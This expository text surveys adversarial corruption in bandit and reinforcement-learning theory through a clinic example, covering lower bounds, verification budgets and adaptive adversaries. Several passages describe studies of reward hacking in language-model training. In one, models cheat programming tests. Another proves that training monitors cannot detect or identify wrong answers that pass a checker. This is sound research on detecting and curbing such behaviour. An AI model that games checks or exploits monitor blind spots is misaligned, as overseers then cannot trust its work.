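In both worlds, the clinic sees two drugs that each work exactly half the time. Since the data have the same distribution, so do the clinic's choices, whatever algorithm it uses. Let q be the expected share of patients who receive B. The clinic's nominal regret per patient is 0.05 × q in world 1 and 0.05 × (1 − q) in world 2. These add up to 0.05, so at least one is 0.025 or more. Over 11,000 patients, about 1,000 episodes are corrupt, and the clinic loses at least 275 recoveries in one of the worlds.

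Knowing the adversary's rule, the figure of 1/11 and the description of both worlds would not help the clinic. The data also fit a third world, in which B really works half the time and no episodes are corrupted.

Statisticians call a quantity like B's success rate *partially identifiable*. If 1/11 of the values behind an observed rate of 0.5 are arbitrary numbers between 0 and 1, the true rate could be anything from 0.45 to 0.55, and more patients will not narrow this interval. Altschuler and colleagues compare the problem to estimating the median age of a population by asking people only which decade they were born in. They show that an adversary can make two similar arms indistinguishable "even with infinite samples". *Mean-based Best Arm Identification in Stochastic Bandits under Reward Contamination* (Mukherjee, Tajer and colleagues, 2021) reaches the same conclusion about average rewards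 when an adversary has a fixed probability of replacing each reward. A learner can still find the best arm if that arm leads the others by more than the width of the uncertainty.

The adversary in this example is not adaptive, because it could toss all its coins before the first patient arrives, without looking at the clinic's policy or records. Staying hidden and responding to the learner are therefore separate assumptions. An adaptive adversary can also be easy to notice if, for example, it waits until the clinic has settled on B and then makes B fail for every later patient who receives it.

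The bias from corrupted episodes persists if their share stays fixed, but it shrinks as data accumulates if their number stays fixed. If 30 of 10,000 samples of B are false, they move its average by at most 0.003. The standard error of that average is 0.005, so the clinic could not detect the change even if it knew the true rate. The change also matters little, because chance is the larger source of error. With 30 false samples, this is true once the clinic has more than 3,600 samples in total. With fewer samples, the bias can be larger than the error from chance, so an adversary that can corrupt only a few episodes does best to corrupt them early.

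At the other extreme, the adversary faces no limit. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) study corruption that depends on the state and never stops, as when a cleaning robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and reports the maximum. For any true reward function with values between 0 and 1, consider the reversed function, in which a reward of r becomes 1 − r. Some pattern of corruption makes the two look identical to the robot, so it cannot tell whether showering is good and baking cakes is bad, or the reverse. Every policy that does well under one function does badly under the other, so any learner's worst-case regret is at least half of the largest regret possible.

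Everitt and colleagues then make the problem easier by assuming that some states are known to be safe, such as the laboratory where the designers built the robot, and that only a limited number of the others are corrupt. They prove that a learner that reasons carefully about possible corruption can still have close to the maximum regret. They get better results by giving the robot richer data, such as by letting it watch a human act.

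### A limit that more data cannot remove

The two-world argument also works for tasks with many steps. Zhang and colleagues let the adversary corrupt a fraction ε of all episodes. Their tasks have a discount factor γ < 1 instead of a fixed horizon H, so a reward's value is multiplied by γ for each step of delay. A reward of 1 at every step is then worth 1/(1 − γ) in total, and this quantity replaces H in the argument.

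They prove that for any algorithm there is an MDP in which, with probability at least 1/4, the algorithm fails to find a policy within

ε / (2(1 − γ))

of the optimum. With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, this error is 0.5, where the highest possible value is 10. The bound does not depend on the number of episodes, so it holds however long the learner trains.

The proof uses two MDPs with three states each. From the starting state, the learner moves either to a good state, where it receives a reward of 1 at every step from then on, or to a bad state, where it receives no reward. One action leads to the good state with probability 1/2 in both MDPs. The other leads there with probability (1 − ε)/2 in the first MDP and (1 + ε)/2 in the second. With ε = 0.1, these probabilities are 0.45 and 0.55, the same as for drug B. Choosing the wrong action lowers the chance of reaching the good state by ε/2, which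 reduces the expected discounted return by ε/2 × 1/(1 − γ).

In the clinic example, the adversary makes both worlds look like one halfway between them. Zhang and colleagues' adversary corrupts only the first MDP, making it look exactly like the second. An adversary that plans in advance can do this by taking a share 2ε/(1 + ε) of the uncertain action's transitions, or 2/11 when ε = 0.1, and sending them to the good state. The adversary in their theorem (described fully in a later section) is more powerful because it sees each outcome before deciding whether to alter it. It redirects only transitions that would have gone to the bad state, and on average needs to do so in only a fraction ε of episodes.

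The figure of 1/4 is the product of two probabilities. The number of transitions the adversary must alter is random, but with probability at least 1/2 it stays within the adversary's budget. When it does, the learner cannot tell the MDPs apart, so in at least one of them it picks the wrong policy at least half the time. This may be the second MDP, where all the data are genuine. A learner that distrusts good results from the uncertain action avoids being misled in the first MDP but needlessly gives up reward in the second.

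The unavoidable error can be much larger if the learner cannot choose its own data. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) considers a learner that receives a fixed data set, a fraction ε of which an adversary has altered. The lower bound again compares two MDPs, which differ only in the reward for the state-action pair that appears least often in the data. In one of them, this pair is the best choice, but the data contain so few positive rewards for it that the adversary can set them all to zero. The data then have the same likelihood under both MDPs, so the learner must lose on the order of HSAε in one of them. The extra factor SA arises because the adversary can concentrate all its corruption on the pair with the least data.

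### Knowing that some episodes are corrupt

A learner may be able to infer that corruption is common without being able to identify any corrupted episode. Suppose the clinic in world 1 knows from an earlier trial that B works 45% of the time. After 10,000 patients on B, it finds a rate of 50%, ten standard errors too high. It can conclude that at least about one record in eleven is false, since each false record can add at most one recovery. But even if it also knows that the adversary only adds recoveries, each recorded recovery has only a 2/11 chance, or 18%, of being false.

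The clinic does not need to identify the false recoveries, because it already knows that A is better and can subtract their expected number from the total. Algorithms that tolerate corruption do not have to identify the corrupted episodes either, because their task is to choose good policies. A later section describes a statistical test by Wei and colleagues that detects when a learner has underestimated the total corruption, without showing which episodes were corrupted.

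In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove separate results on detecting errors and on identifying them, for a related problem in training language models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic checker rewards each answer that passes, including some wrong ones. The checker's errors are fixed and do not vary from episode to episode, but as in the clinic, the learner sees only the reward.

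Moya and colleagues compare a case in which every accepted answer is right with one in which some are wrong. If the checker accepts the same answers in both cases, the full training record has the same distribution, even if it includes every computed gradient and probability. Any monitor that reads this record therefore raises the alarm equally often in both cases, so its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate.

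The monitor still cannot identify which answers are wrong even if it is told that errors exist. For any accepted answer, some assignment of right and wrong fits the record and makes the monitor misjudge that answer with probability at least 1/2. Moya and colleagues also show that no training method using only this record can guarantee to make wrong answers rarer without making right ones rarer too, because swapping the right and wrong answers could leave the record unchanged.

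These results allow for every assignment of right and wrong that fits the checker's verdicts. A learner that also knows, for example, that at most 1% of episodes are corrupted can rule out many of these assignments. The guarantees for corrupted episodes are possible because C is usually much smaller than K.

### Paying to check the data

The two-world argument no longer applies if the learner can get some data that the adversary cannot corrupt. In the clinic example, about 270 verified results for drug B are enough to tell the worlds apart with a 5% chance of error, while no number of unverified results is enough. *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2021) studies how many such checks a bandit learner needs. In each round, the learner can accept the reported reward, which may be false, or use a check to see the true one.

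The paper's simplest algorithm, Secure-ETC, first explores and verifies every reward until the probability that it has picked the wrong arm is at most 1/T. It then plays the chosen arm for the rest of the run and ignores all further rewards, so the attacker can no longer affect its choices. The expected regret is of order log T, the same order as without an attack, even if the attacker falsifies every unverified reward. Without verification, no algorithm can achieve sublinear regret against such an attacker.

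The number of checks is of order log T / Δ² for each inferior arm, where Δ is its distance from the best one. For two arms with Δ = 0.05, and ignoring constants, this comes to about 3,700 checks in a run of 10,000 rounds and about 5,500 in a run of a million, so checks take up a much smaller share of a long run. Rangi and colleagues prove that no algorithm can achieve regret of order log T if its number of checks grows more slowly than log T. Secure-ETC also has a small chance of never leaving its first phase, so the paper offers an alternative, Secure-UCB, that mixes checking with ordinary exploration.

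The results are less favourable when the learner can afford only B checks. Against an attacker with no limit, the worst-case regret is at least of order T/√B, so a learner that checks a vanishing share of rounds cannot fully recover. If each check costs as much as one unit of regret, the total cost is at least of order T^(2/3), or about 10,000 for a million rounds. (The logarithmic results above hold for a fixed Δ, whereas this bound allows Δ to shrink as T grows.)

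If the attacker is limited too, the learner can do better. Rangi and colleagues' Secure-BARBAR algorithm handles an attacker with total corruption C who must act before seeing which arm the learner draws. Over T rounds with B checks, its regret is of order min(C, T/√B) plus the usual logarithmic terms, ignoring other factors. With a million rounds and 10,000 checks, T/√B is 10,000, so the checks improve the guarantee only if C is larger than 10,000. Rangi and colleagues have a comparable result against an attacker who sees the draw first, but only when the learner knows C.

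Rangi and colleagues study bandits in which an attacker intercepts the message reporting the reward, and they leave reinforcement learning with more than one state to future work. In their setting the learner can look up the true reward, just as the clinic can phone the patient if a clerk enters a recovery as a failure. But whole-episode corruption can also change what happens to the patient. If a faulty batch of drug X made the patient worse, the record is accurate, and nobody can look up what a good batch would have done. A check can then show only that the episode was corrupt. The clinic can leave that episode out, provided it chooses which episodes to check without regard to their results. Otherwise it repeats the mistake of discarding only the suspicious ones.

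Two experiments with language models suggest that partial checking can work in practice. Moya and colleagues trained a small model to replace digits in a sequence, with a checker that looked only at the last two digits. After ordinary training, 99.4% of the model's answers passed the checker but only 2.2% were right. When they properly checked a random quarter of the accepted answers and used the results to correct the training, 95.2% of answers were right. Checking all the accepted answers raised this only to 97.2%.

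Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, found that success also depends on which answers the learner checks. They trained a model on programming problems, and at the start about a quarter of its answers cheated the tests. The model wrote 16 answers to each problem, and training reinforced those that scored above the group's average. A cheating answer therefore gained most when few others in its group passed. The learner could check only a third of the passing answers. Checking groups with few passing answers first almost eliminated cheating within about ten training steps. Checking groups in random order, with the same limit and penalty, left 36% to 52% of answers cheating.

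A budget of 20% also worked, but with 10% the cheating rate rose to about 40% in one run and 45% in another. When Li and colleagues made each correction about three times as strong in a further run with the 10% budget, cheating almost disappeared. The penalty also mattered, because when an answer found to involve cheating received only the score of a failed answer, checking the most valuable groups first did no better than checking random ones.

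These runs lasted only 40 steps, and the thorough check took few resources to run in both of the paper's test environments. Li and colleagues also assume that this check is reliable, and warn that if it had blind spots, training would push the model towards them.

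## Corruption planned in advance and corruption that responds to the learner

The adversary in the two-world example tossed its coins without looking at the learner, and nobody could have detected its corruption. An adversary that watches the learner has a different advantage, because it can choose which episodes to corrupt and what false results to give based on what the learner is doing. How much this helps depends on the learner's algorithm, since corruption planned in advance works just as well against some algorithms and is almost useless against others.

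### What the adversary knows when it acts

Four versions of the adversary differ in what they can use when they decide what to do in episode k:

- Random contamination corrupts each episode with the same fixed probability, independently of everything else.
- An oblivious adversary can choose any episodes and any replacement MDPs, but it fixes them all before the first episode.
- An adversary that adapts to the past also uses the states, actions and rewards of episodes 1 to k − 1.
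- An adversary that also sees the current policy uses those records and the randomised policy π_k. Lykouris and colleagues assume this adversary in their 2019 model.

Each version can do whatever the versions above it can do, so a guarantee against the last one covers all four. All four commit to their corruption before the learner makes its draw for the current episode. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* calls this weak corruption. The next section covers adversaries that see more.

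*Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta, Koren and Talwar, 2019) compares its adaptive adversary with two models of random contamination. One contaminates each round independently with probability η. The other, from Altschuler and colleagues, picks rounds uniformly at random and replaces their rewards with draws from an "outlier" distribution.

Arora and colleagues formally distinguish oblivious from adaptive adversaries. In their version of the bandit problem, the adversary fixes a loss function f_t for every round t before the game starts, but f_t may depend on all the learner's actions so far, x_1 to x_t. The adversary is oblivious if f_t depends only on the current action x_t. An adaptive adversary can therefore also plan in advance, as long as its plan consists of rules of the form "if the learner has done this, do that". Adversaries with a memory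 of m rounds lie between the two, because their losses depend only on the current action and the m before it. An oblivious adversary has a memory of zero and a fully adaptive one has an unlimited memory, as *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) also notes.

Watching the learner helps an adversary only if it reveals something the adversary could not have worked out beforehand. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) notes that a deterministic learner cannot achieve sublinear regret against an adaptive adversary. In a bandit problem where the adversary sets every loss, such a learner also fails against an oblivious adversary, which can run a copy of the algorithm in advance and assign a loss of 1 to the arm it chooses in each round.

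This trick stops working when most episodes are clean, because their outcomes are random and the learner's later policies depend on them. Unlike an adversary that plans everything in advance, one that watches the run learns how the nominal environment's random outcomes turned out and whatever the learner's behaviour reveals about its private random choices.

### A model that fixes the corrupted rounds first

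Adaptive adversaries are common in this literature, but not universal. *Taming the Monster Every Context* (Qin and Zhang, 2026) studies contextual bandits, one-step problems in which the learner sees some information, such as a patient's medical record, before it chooses an action. The adversary first picks at most C of the T rounds, in which it may replace the context and rewards with anything. In all other rounds, the learner gets genuine draws. The assumption does not require the adversary to choose the false values in advance, so only the timing of the corruption has to be oblivious.

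Their algorithm fits a reward function from a finite class F, which contains the true one, to the data of the previous epoch. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so each corrupted round changes the total squared error of any candidate function by at most 1, and C rounds change it by at most C. Corruption therefore adds C to a statistical error of order log |F|, and the regret is of order

√(T · D · (C + log |F|))

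up to logarithmic factors. D measures how hard it is to explore, and equals the number of actions in the simplest case. With T = 10,000, D = 2 and log |F| = 5, the bound is about 316 without corruption and about 1,450 with C = 100, ignoring constants.

The algorithm uses C to decide how much to explore, so the learner must know C or an upper bound on it. Gupta and colleagues prove a bound for ordinary bandits that holds against an adaptive adversary without requiring the learner to know C. This bound grows only like the number of arms times C, plus logarithmic terms. With two arms and C = 100, the corruption term is 200. The 2026 bound is larger, even though its adversary is weaker, because the learning problem is more general. Comparing bounds from different papers therefore reveals little about how much adaptivity helps an adversary. The effect is easier to see when the learner stays the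 same and only the adversary changes.

### Early episodes

Corruption does the most damage early in the run, as earlier sections noted, and an adversary can exploit this without watching the learner. In the example of the clinic that sees each patient once, now suppose that drug A cures 60% of patients and drug B 50%. The clinic uses active arm elimination, a standard bandit algorithm that tries the drugs in turn and drops one for good once its average is below the other's by more than the sum of their margins of error. A typical margin after n trials of each drug, used by Lykouris and colleagues in 2018, is √(ln(2AT/δ) / n), where A is the number of arms.

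With two drugs, 10,000 patients and δ = 0.1, the margin is about √(12.9/n). If the adversary makes A always fail and B always succeed, the averages differ by 1, and the clinic drops A after 52 trials of each drug. The adversary has corrupted 104 episodes, and the clinic loses 0.1 recoveries per patient over the remaining 9,896, or about 990 in total. With a million patients, the adversary needs to corrupt only 142 episodes to cause a loss of about 100,000 recoveries. An oblivious adversary can carry out this attack because the clinic always begins by alternating the drugs.

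Some models of contamination rule out this attack. Gupta and colleagues describe a model in which corruption may never shrink the gap between the best arm and the others by more than a constant factor, which excludes almost any corruption at the beginning. Another model requires that at most a fraction η of the rounds up to any point be corrupt. With η = 1%, at most one of the first hundred episodes can be corrupt.

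The 2018 proof that regret must grow linearly with C also relies on early corruption. A learner with logarithmic regret on clean data can try a worse-looking arm only about log T / Δ² times, where Δ is the gap between the arms, so there must be a long stretch of rounds in which it tries that arm only a constant number of times. The adversary corrupts every round before this stretch to make the better arm look worse, and the learner then collects too little new data to correct the mistake. The adversary can find such a stretch from the algorithm's average behaviour, so here too it can plan the corruption in advance.

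### Why optimism fails

Optimistic algorithms never rule out an action permanently, so corrupting a block of early episodes may not be enough to defeat them. Suppose the clinic scores each drug by its average plus a bonus of √(2 ln K / n) after n trials, and prescribes the drug with the higher score. With K = 10,000, the bonus is √(18.4/n). If the adversary makes A fail throughout the first 104 episodes and then stops, the clinic has seen about 20 failures of A. It soon tries A again because the bonus is still large. The clinic recovers because A's results are genuine from then on, so A's average rises towards 0.6 and eventually overtakes B's.

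An adaptive adversary can keep responding throughout the run, corrupting an episode only when the clinic is about to prescribe A. It can predict the next drug from the records of past patients because the clinic's rule is deterministic. After 63 failures, A's score is √(18.4/63), or about 0.541. If B's average stays at 0.5, B's score is still 0.543 at the end of the run, so the clinic never tries A again. The adversary has corrupted 63 episodes out of 10,000, and the clinic has lost about 994 recoveries. With a million patients, the adversary corrupts 109 episodes and the clinic loses about 100,000 recoveries. The number of corrupted episodes grows like the logarithm of K, while the regret grows in proportion to K.

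An oblivious adversary could hardly copy this attack, because it would not know which episodes to corrupt. After 50 trials of A, the next trials come about 200 episodes apart, but B's random results typically shift their timing by nearly 400 episodes. To be sure of corrupting every trial of A, the adversary would have to corrupt most of the run.

Lykouris and colleagues pointed out this weakness in both elimination and UCB, the optimistic rule in this example, in 2018. They traced it partly to the algorithms' deterministic choices, which let an adversary spoil the best arm whenever the learner is about to pick it. Optimistic algorithms for linear bandits have the same problem. According to *Stochastic Linear Optimization with Adversarial Corruption* (2019), two standard ones, OFUL and ConfidenceBall, suffer regret proportional to T even when the amount of corruption seems small. *Near Optimal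 Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses* (2020) suggests that UCB may be the easiest bandit algorithm to exploit, compared with randomized ones, although the paper's attack works only on UCB.

UCBVI is just as vulnerable in an MDP. Its policy for the next episode is a deterministic function of the records, so the adversary knows which action the learner will take in each state.

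### When the learner tosses its coin

Random exploration is harder to target, but only if the learner makes its random choice at the right time. Suppose that a clinic prescribes A to almost everyone and tries B on 1% of its K = 10,000 patients to find out whether B is better. The adversary can corrupt C = 100 episodes and wants to make B look bad, so it gains only when it hits one of the roughly 100 episodes in which the clinic tries B. The clinic could choose these episodes in several ways:

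- It tries B on every hundredth patient.
- For each patient, it tosses a coin that comes up "B" one time in a hundred, and then commits to a policy that prescribes the chosen drug with certainty.
- It does the same but tosses the coin once for every ten patients, and all ten receive the same drug.
- It commits to a randomised policy, "A with probability 0.99 and B with probability 0.01", and tosses the coin only after the adversary has acted.

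The table shows how many exploratory episodes each adversary can hit on average.

| Adversary | Every 100th patient | Coin tossed before the adversary looks | One such coin per ten patients | Coin tossed after the adversary acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random contamination (1% of episodes) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Oblivious | 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Adapts to the past | 100 | 1 | 83 | 1 |
| Also sees the current policy | 100 | 96 | 88 | 1 |

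A fixed schedule gives no protection, since anyone who knows the algorithm knows the schedule. Tossing a fresh coin for every patient defeats an adversary that sees only the past, because earlier tosses carry no information about the next one. But if the clinic tosses the coin before it commits to a policy, the policy reveals the outcome, and the adversary can corrupt only the episodes whose policy prescribes B. It corrupts about 96 of them on average rather than 100, because the number of exploratory episodes varies by about 10 either way, so the adversary either runs out of corruption or has some left over.

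If the clinic flips one coin for every ten patients, an adversary that sees only past episodes misses the first exploratory episode in each group. It can then infer what the clinic is doing and corrupt the other nine.

If the clinic tosses its coin after the adversary has acted, each corrupted episode has a 1% chance of being exploratory, whatever the adversary knows about the past. An adversary that corrupts 100 episodes therefore can't corrupt more than one exploratory episode on average. To corrupt 96 exploratory episodes, it would have to corrupt about 9,600 episodes in total.

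Suppose that B cures 60% of patients and A cures 50%. With one false failure in 100 trials, B's average is about 0.594, and the clinic can see that B is better. With 96 false failures, the average is about 0.02, so the clinic stays with A and about a thousand fewer patients recover. The 2019 algorithm of Lykouris and colleagues also makes random choices within each episode that the adversary cannot see when it commits. These choices limit the damage, as explained in a later section.

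### Rewarding the least likely action

Some losses do not depend on the adversary seeing the policy, even though they appear to. Lykouris and colleagues (2019) use an environment of H separate bandits, one per step, to show that per-episode regret must contain a term of order CH. The learner's actions do not affect the transitions. The adversary corrupts the first C episodes. At each step, it looks at the policy π_k, finds the action the learner is least likely to take, and sets the reward of every other action to 0. Suppose the remaining action has reward 1.

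With A actions, the least likely one has probability at most 1/A. The learner's expected reward is therefore at most 1/A per step, while a competitor that knows the corrupted MDP gets 1. The learner loses at least 1 − 1/A per step, or (1 − 1/A)CH in total. The paper's bound is CH, which is the right order of magnitude but slightly too large for a learner that randomises. With two actions, H = 2 and C = 100, the loss is at least 100.

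An oblivious adversary can do equally well on average. Before the run, it picks the rewarded action for each step of each corrupted episode uniformly at random. At each of these steps, the learner takes the rewarded action with probability 1/A, whatever its policy, so its expected loss is again (1 − 1/A)CH. Since this is an average over all possible plans, at least one fixed plan must cause an expected loss at least that large.

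The example therefore proves that the loss is unavoidable, but not that adaptivity makes it worse. The adaptive adversary does guarantee a loss of at least 100 in every run, whereas the loss from a random plan can vary by about 7 either way if the learner's policies are deterministic. A deterministic learner can lose the full CH, or 200, because its least likely actions have probability zero. But an oblivious adversary that knows the algorithm can cause the same loss. It controls everything that happens in the first C episodes, so it can remove all randomness from them and compute each of the learner's policies in advance.

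### What adaptivity changes in the proofs

If the adversary is adaptive, C depends on chance, so a proof cannot treat it as a fixed number. Suppose the clinic tosses its coin in each episode after the adversary has acted. The adversary corrupts every episode until it hits an exploratory one, then stops. It corrupts 100 episodes on average, but in about one run in ten it corrupts 10 or fewer. In those runs at least a tenth of the corrupted episodes are exploratory, although each episode had only a 1% chance of being exploratory.

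A proof therefore cannot fix C = 10 and treat the clinic's ten coin tosses as independent, since C came to 10 only because of how the coin fell.

Gupta and colleagues solve this problem by following the process one round at a time. Let c_t be 1 if the adversary corrupts round t, and Y_t be 1 if the learner explores in that round, which happens with probability q. Consider the quantity

(Y_t − q) · c_t

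After the adversary has decided but before the learner tosses its coin, c_t is a known number and Y_t − q has mean zero, so their product also has mean zero. This holds in every round, however the adversary uses the past. The products therefore form a martingale difference sequence, and their sum stays close to zero with high probability even though they are not independent. In the clinic, the inequality that Gupta and colleagues use implies that, with probability at least 99%, the number of corrupted exploratory episodes is at most 2qC + 4.6.

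With q = 0.01 and C = 100, that allows at most six. If the adversary had fixed its 100 episodes in advance, the binomial distribution would give at most four with the same confidence. Adaptivity raises the bound only a little here because the adversary still decides whether to corrupt each round before seeing the coin flip. If it saw the flip first, Y_t − q would no longer average zero in the rounds it chose to corrupt, and the argument would fail.

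An adaptive adversary can also bias the clean data. Suppose that B cures half of all patients and the clinic gives it to two of them. The adversary corrupts the second episode only if the first patient recovers. Even if the clinic knew which episodes were corrupt and discarded them, its average would be biased. With probability 1/2, the first patient recovers and the clinic keeps only that result, for an average of 1. Otherwise, it keeps both results, and the average is 0 or 0.5 with equal probability. The expected average is therefore 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625, higher than the true cure rate of 0.5. An oblivious adversary could not cause this bias because it would choose episodes independently of the results.

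A similar bias arises in optimistic algorithms even without an adversary, because the learner stops trying an action after bad results. Proofs for these algorithms account for the bias by using bounds that hold for every possible number of samples at once. These bounds also cover an adversary that decides when the clean samples end.

A bound on average regret contains the average of C, as Gupta and colleagues show for their algorithm. With an adaptive adversary, that average can depend on the learner's policy, as in the earlier two-patient example.

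### What adaptivity changes in the meaning of regret

Standard regret compares the learner with a competitor who acts differently while the adversary keeps reacting to the learner. Arora and colleagues point out that a learner could exploit this. Suppose that whenever the learner takes a certain action, the adversary gives every action a loss of 1 in the next round. If the learner keeps repeating that action, it and all its competitors lose 1 in every round after the first. Its regret then stays constant, even though it has done nothing to reduce its own loss.

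A similar problem can arise unintentionally with EXP3, a widely used algorithm for adversarial bandits. EXP3 keeps a probability for each arm and lowers it when the arm does badly. Arora and colleagues consider an adversary that repeats EXP3's calculations and sets each arm's loss equal to its current probability. The arms EXP3 is more likely to choose get higher losses, so its probabilities drift towards equality. With two arms, EXP3 then loses about 1/2 per round. Always playing either arm against the same losses would also lose about 1/2 per round, so standard regret is small.

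But a learner that always chose the same arm would face different losses, because the adversary would calculate what EXP3 would do given that arm's results. EXP3 would choose the arm with lower and lower probability, and the arm's loss would fall too. The learner's total loss over T rounds would grow more slowly than T. EXP3's policy regret, which compares EXP3 with this learner, grows in proportion to T.

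Arora and colleagues also prove a positive result for adversaries with a memory of m rounds. The learner divides the run into batches of τ rounds, repeats one action throughout each batch, and gives an ordinary bandit algorithm only the average loss of the batch. After the first m rounds of a batch, the adversary remembers nothing but the current action, so the learner observes the losses that it would have had if it had always played that action. If the ordinary algorithm has regret R(J) over J rounds, the policy regret is at most

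τ · R(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ

Longer batches reduce the part of the run that earlier actions can affect, but they leave the algorithm fewer batches to learn from. If R(J) is of order √J, the best batch length is of order T^(1/3), which gives policy regret of order T^(2/3). For a million rounds and a memory of one round, batches of 100 make each of the two main terms about 10,000, ignoring constants.

The adversary that provokes losses and the one that copies EXP3 both change the losses in almost every round. Neither could do this in the corrupted-episode model if most episodes are clean, so nominal regret remains a useful measure there even when the adversary has unlimited memory.

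### Whether results from statistics settle the matter

Statisticians have asked how much adaptivity helps an adversary that corrupts a fixed sample. An algorithm requests n independent draws from an unknown distribution. An oblivious adversary may replace the distribution with a similar one before the draws, while an adaptive adversary sees the draws and then alters some of them, typically up to a fraction η.

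*On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (Blanc, Lange and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple example in which adaptivity matters. The data are fair coin tosses, and the algorithm answers "yes" if the number of heads is a multiple of 100. In a large sample, the chance of a "yes" is about 1%, and an oblivious adversary can hardly change it. An adaptive adversary can count the heads and get whichever answer it wants by changing at most 50 tosses.

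Few useful algorithms are this vulnerable to adaptive corruption. Blanc and colleagues prove that adaptivity makes almost no difference to "statistical query" algorithms, which use the data only through averages. It also makes little difference when the adversary can only add points, although the algorithm may then need a larger sample.

Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, extend this to all algorithms and a wide range of corruptions. Their method requests a larger sample of m points, lets the adversary alter it, and runs the original algorithm on n of those points chosen at random. In the coin example, the adversary can set the total number of heads among the m tosses but cannot control how many are in the random subset.

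Random selection does not remove all the effects of adaptivity. If the adversary may alter half the coin tosses, it can change the minority to match the majority, so the sample is either all heads or all tails. Independent draws from a single distribution cannot behave this way. But an oblivious adversary can produce the same result by first choosing at random between two distributions, "always heads" and "always tails". Blanc and Valiant prove that some random choice among oblivious plans can always imitate the adaptive adversary closely, and at least one of those plans must be at least as harmful as the average.

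Blanc and Valiant's bound on m, the size of the larger sample, is of order n⁴(ln d)²/ε⁴, where d is the number of values the adversary can give to any one point and ε is the permitted difference in the algorithm's behaviour. For n = 100, d = 2 and ε = 0.1, this is about 480 billion, ignoring constants. Some increase is unavoidable. For example, estimating how many values a uniform distribution can take normally requires a sample of about the square root of that number, but it requires about the full number if an adversary can delete points after seeing them.

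When there are infinitely many possible values, the equivalence can fail completely. In *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries*, Lechner, Bie and Kamath (2025) construct a class of distributions that an algorithm can learn despite an oblivious adversary that adds points, but that no algorithm can learn if the adversary sees the sample before adding points. They describe the problem as somewhat contrived. Their result does not contradict Blanc and Valiant's, because the sample size Blanc and Valiant require for this kind of corruption grows with the logarithm of the number of possible values.

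None of these results covers a learner that interacts with its environment. Blanc and colleagues note that adaptivity means something different in online problems, where the adversary changes the data source in response to the algorithm's earlier behaviour. In the statistical problem, corrupting one point does not affect which genuine points the algorithm receives. In reinforcement learning, a few false records can lead the clinic to stop prescribing a drug, and the clinic then never collects the genuine data that would have corrected them. Choosing a random subset of its records afterwards cannot fix this.

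The equivalence could apply to part of a run. If the learner follows one fixed randomised policy for a batch of episodes, each trajectory is an independent draw, and an adversary that sees only past trajectories knows less than one that sees the entire batch. But the batch would have to be as long as the bound on m requires. The learner could not act on what it learned during the batch until the batch ended, so its regret would grow in proportion to the batch's length.

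## How much of the current episode the adversary sees

Most of the adversaries described so far commit to their corruption before the learner draws its policy for the episode. In other papers, the adversary can wait until it has seen which policy was drawn, or even until it has seen each genuine reward and next state. The extra information mainly helps the adversary avoid corrupting episodes in which corruption would achieve nothing.

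### Five levels of information

We can order adversaries by how much they know when they decide whether and how to corrupt an episode. Each level adds to what adversaries at the previous level know.

1. The adversary knows the history of past episodes.
2. It also sees the randomised policy π_k.
3. It also sees the deterministic policy that the learner drew from π_k.
4. It also sees each state and action of the current episode as it occurs.
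5. It also sees the genuine reward and next state before the learner receives them.

In the clinic example, each patient visits twice, and the clinic uses the X-first plan with probability 0.9 and the Y-first plan with probability 0.1. Under both plans, a patient who returns worse receives Y and recovers half the time. Suppose the adversary wants to make Y look useless for these patients and changes nothing else, to stay hidden. Corrupting an episode then has an effect only if the patient returns worse and would have recovered on Y.

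| What the adversary sees | Chance that a corrupted episode has an effect | Corrupted episodes per false failure |
|---|---|---|
| History, with or without π_k | 0.26 × 0.5 = 0.13 | 7.7 |
| Drawn plan | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 | 2.5 |
| States and drugs as they occur | 0.5 | 2 |
| Genuine outcome as well | 1 | 1 |

The adversary that sees the drawn plan waits for Y-first episodes, because 80% of those patients return worse. But only 100 patients in 1,000 start on Y, which limits it to about 40 false failures at this rate. Each additional false failure would require corrupting ten X-first episodes.

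### When seeing the policy adds nothing

The first two levels are the same if, as noted earlier, the adversary can compute π_k from the algorithm and everything the algorithm has stored. Zhao, Zhou and Gu (2021), in *Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, note that their bandit adversary, which has seen all past information, may be able to predict the learner's policy but cannot be sure which action will follow if the policy is randomised.

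The two levels can differ when the algorithm stores private random choices, as the 2019 algorithm of Lykouris and colleagues does. One algorithm by Chen and colleagues also does this, because it gives each episode's data to a randomly chosen copy of its exploration routine. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* avoids the difference by defining the history so that it always determines the learner's distribution over actions.

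If the learner's policy is deterministic, the third level gives the adversary no extra information either, because an adversary that can compute the policy already knows the result of the draw.

### Hidden draws and hidden outcomes

An adversary can also see the genuine outcomes but not the learner's draw, a case the five levels do not cover. The 2018 bandit protocol works this way, and Zhao and colleagues use the same order of moves.

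The number of episodes the adversary must corrupt depends heavily on which of the two kinds of information it has. Suppose a clinic sees each of 10,000 patients once and prescribes drug B with probability 1% and drug A otherwise. A cures 50% of patients and B cures 60%. The adversary wants B to appear to cure only 40%, so it has to change a third of the recorded recoveries on B to failures. The table shows how many episodes it must corrupt on average in each case.

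| | Draw hidden | Draw visible |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome hidden | 3,333 | 33 |
| Outcome visible | 2,000 | 20 |

Seeing the draw reduces the cost by 99%, compared with 40% for seeing the outcome. Most papers therefore classify adversaries by whether they see the draw, calling them weak if they commit before it and strong if they choose afterwards.

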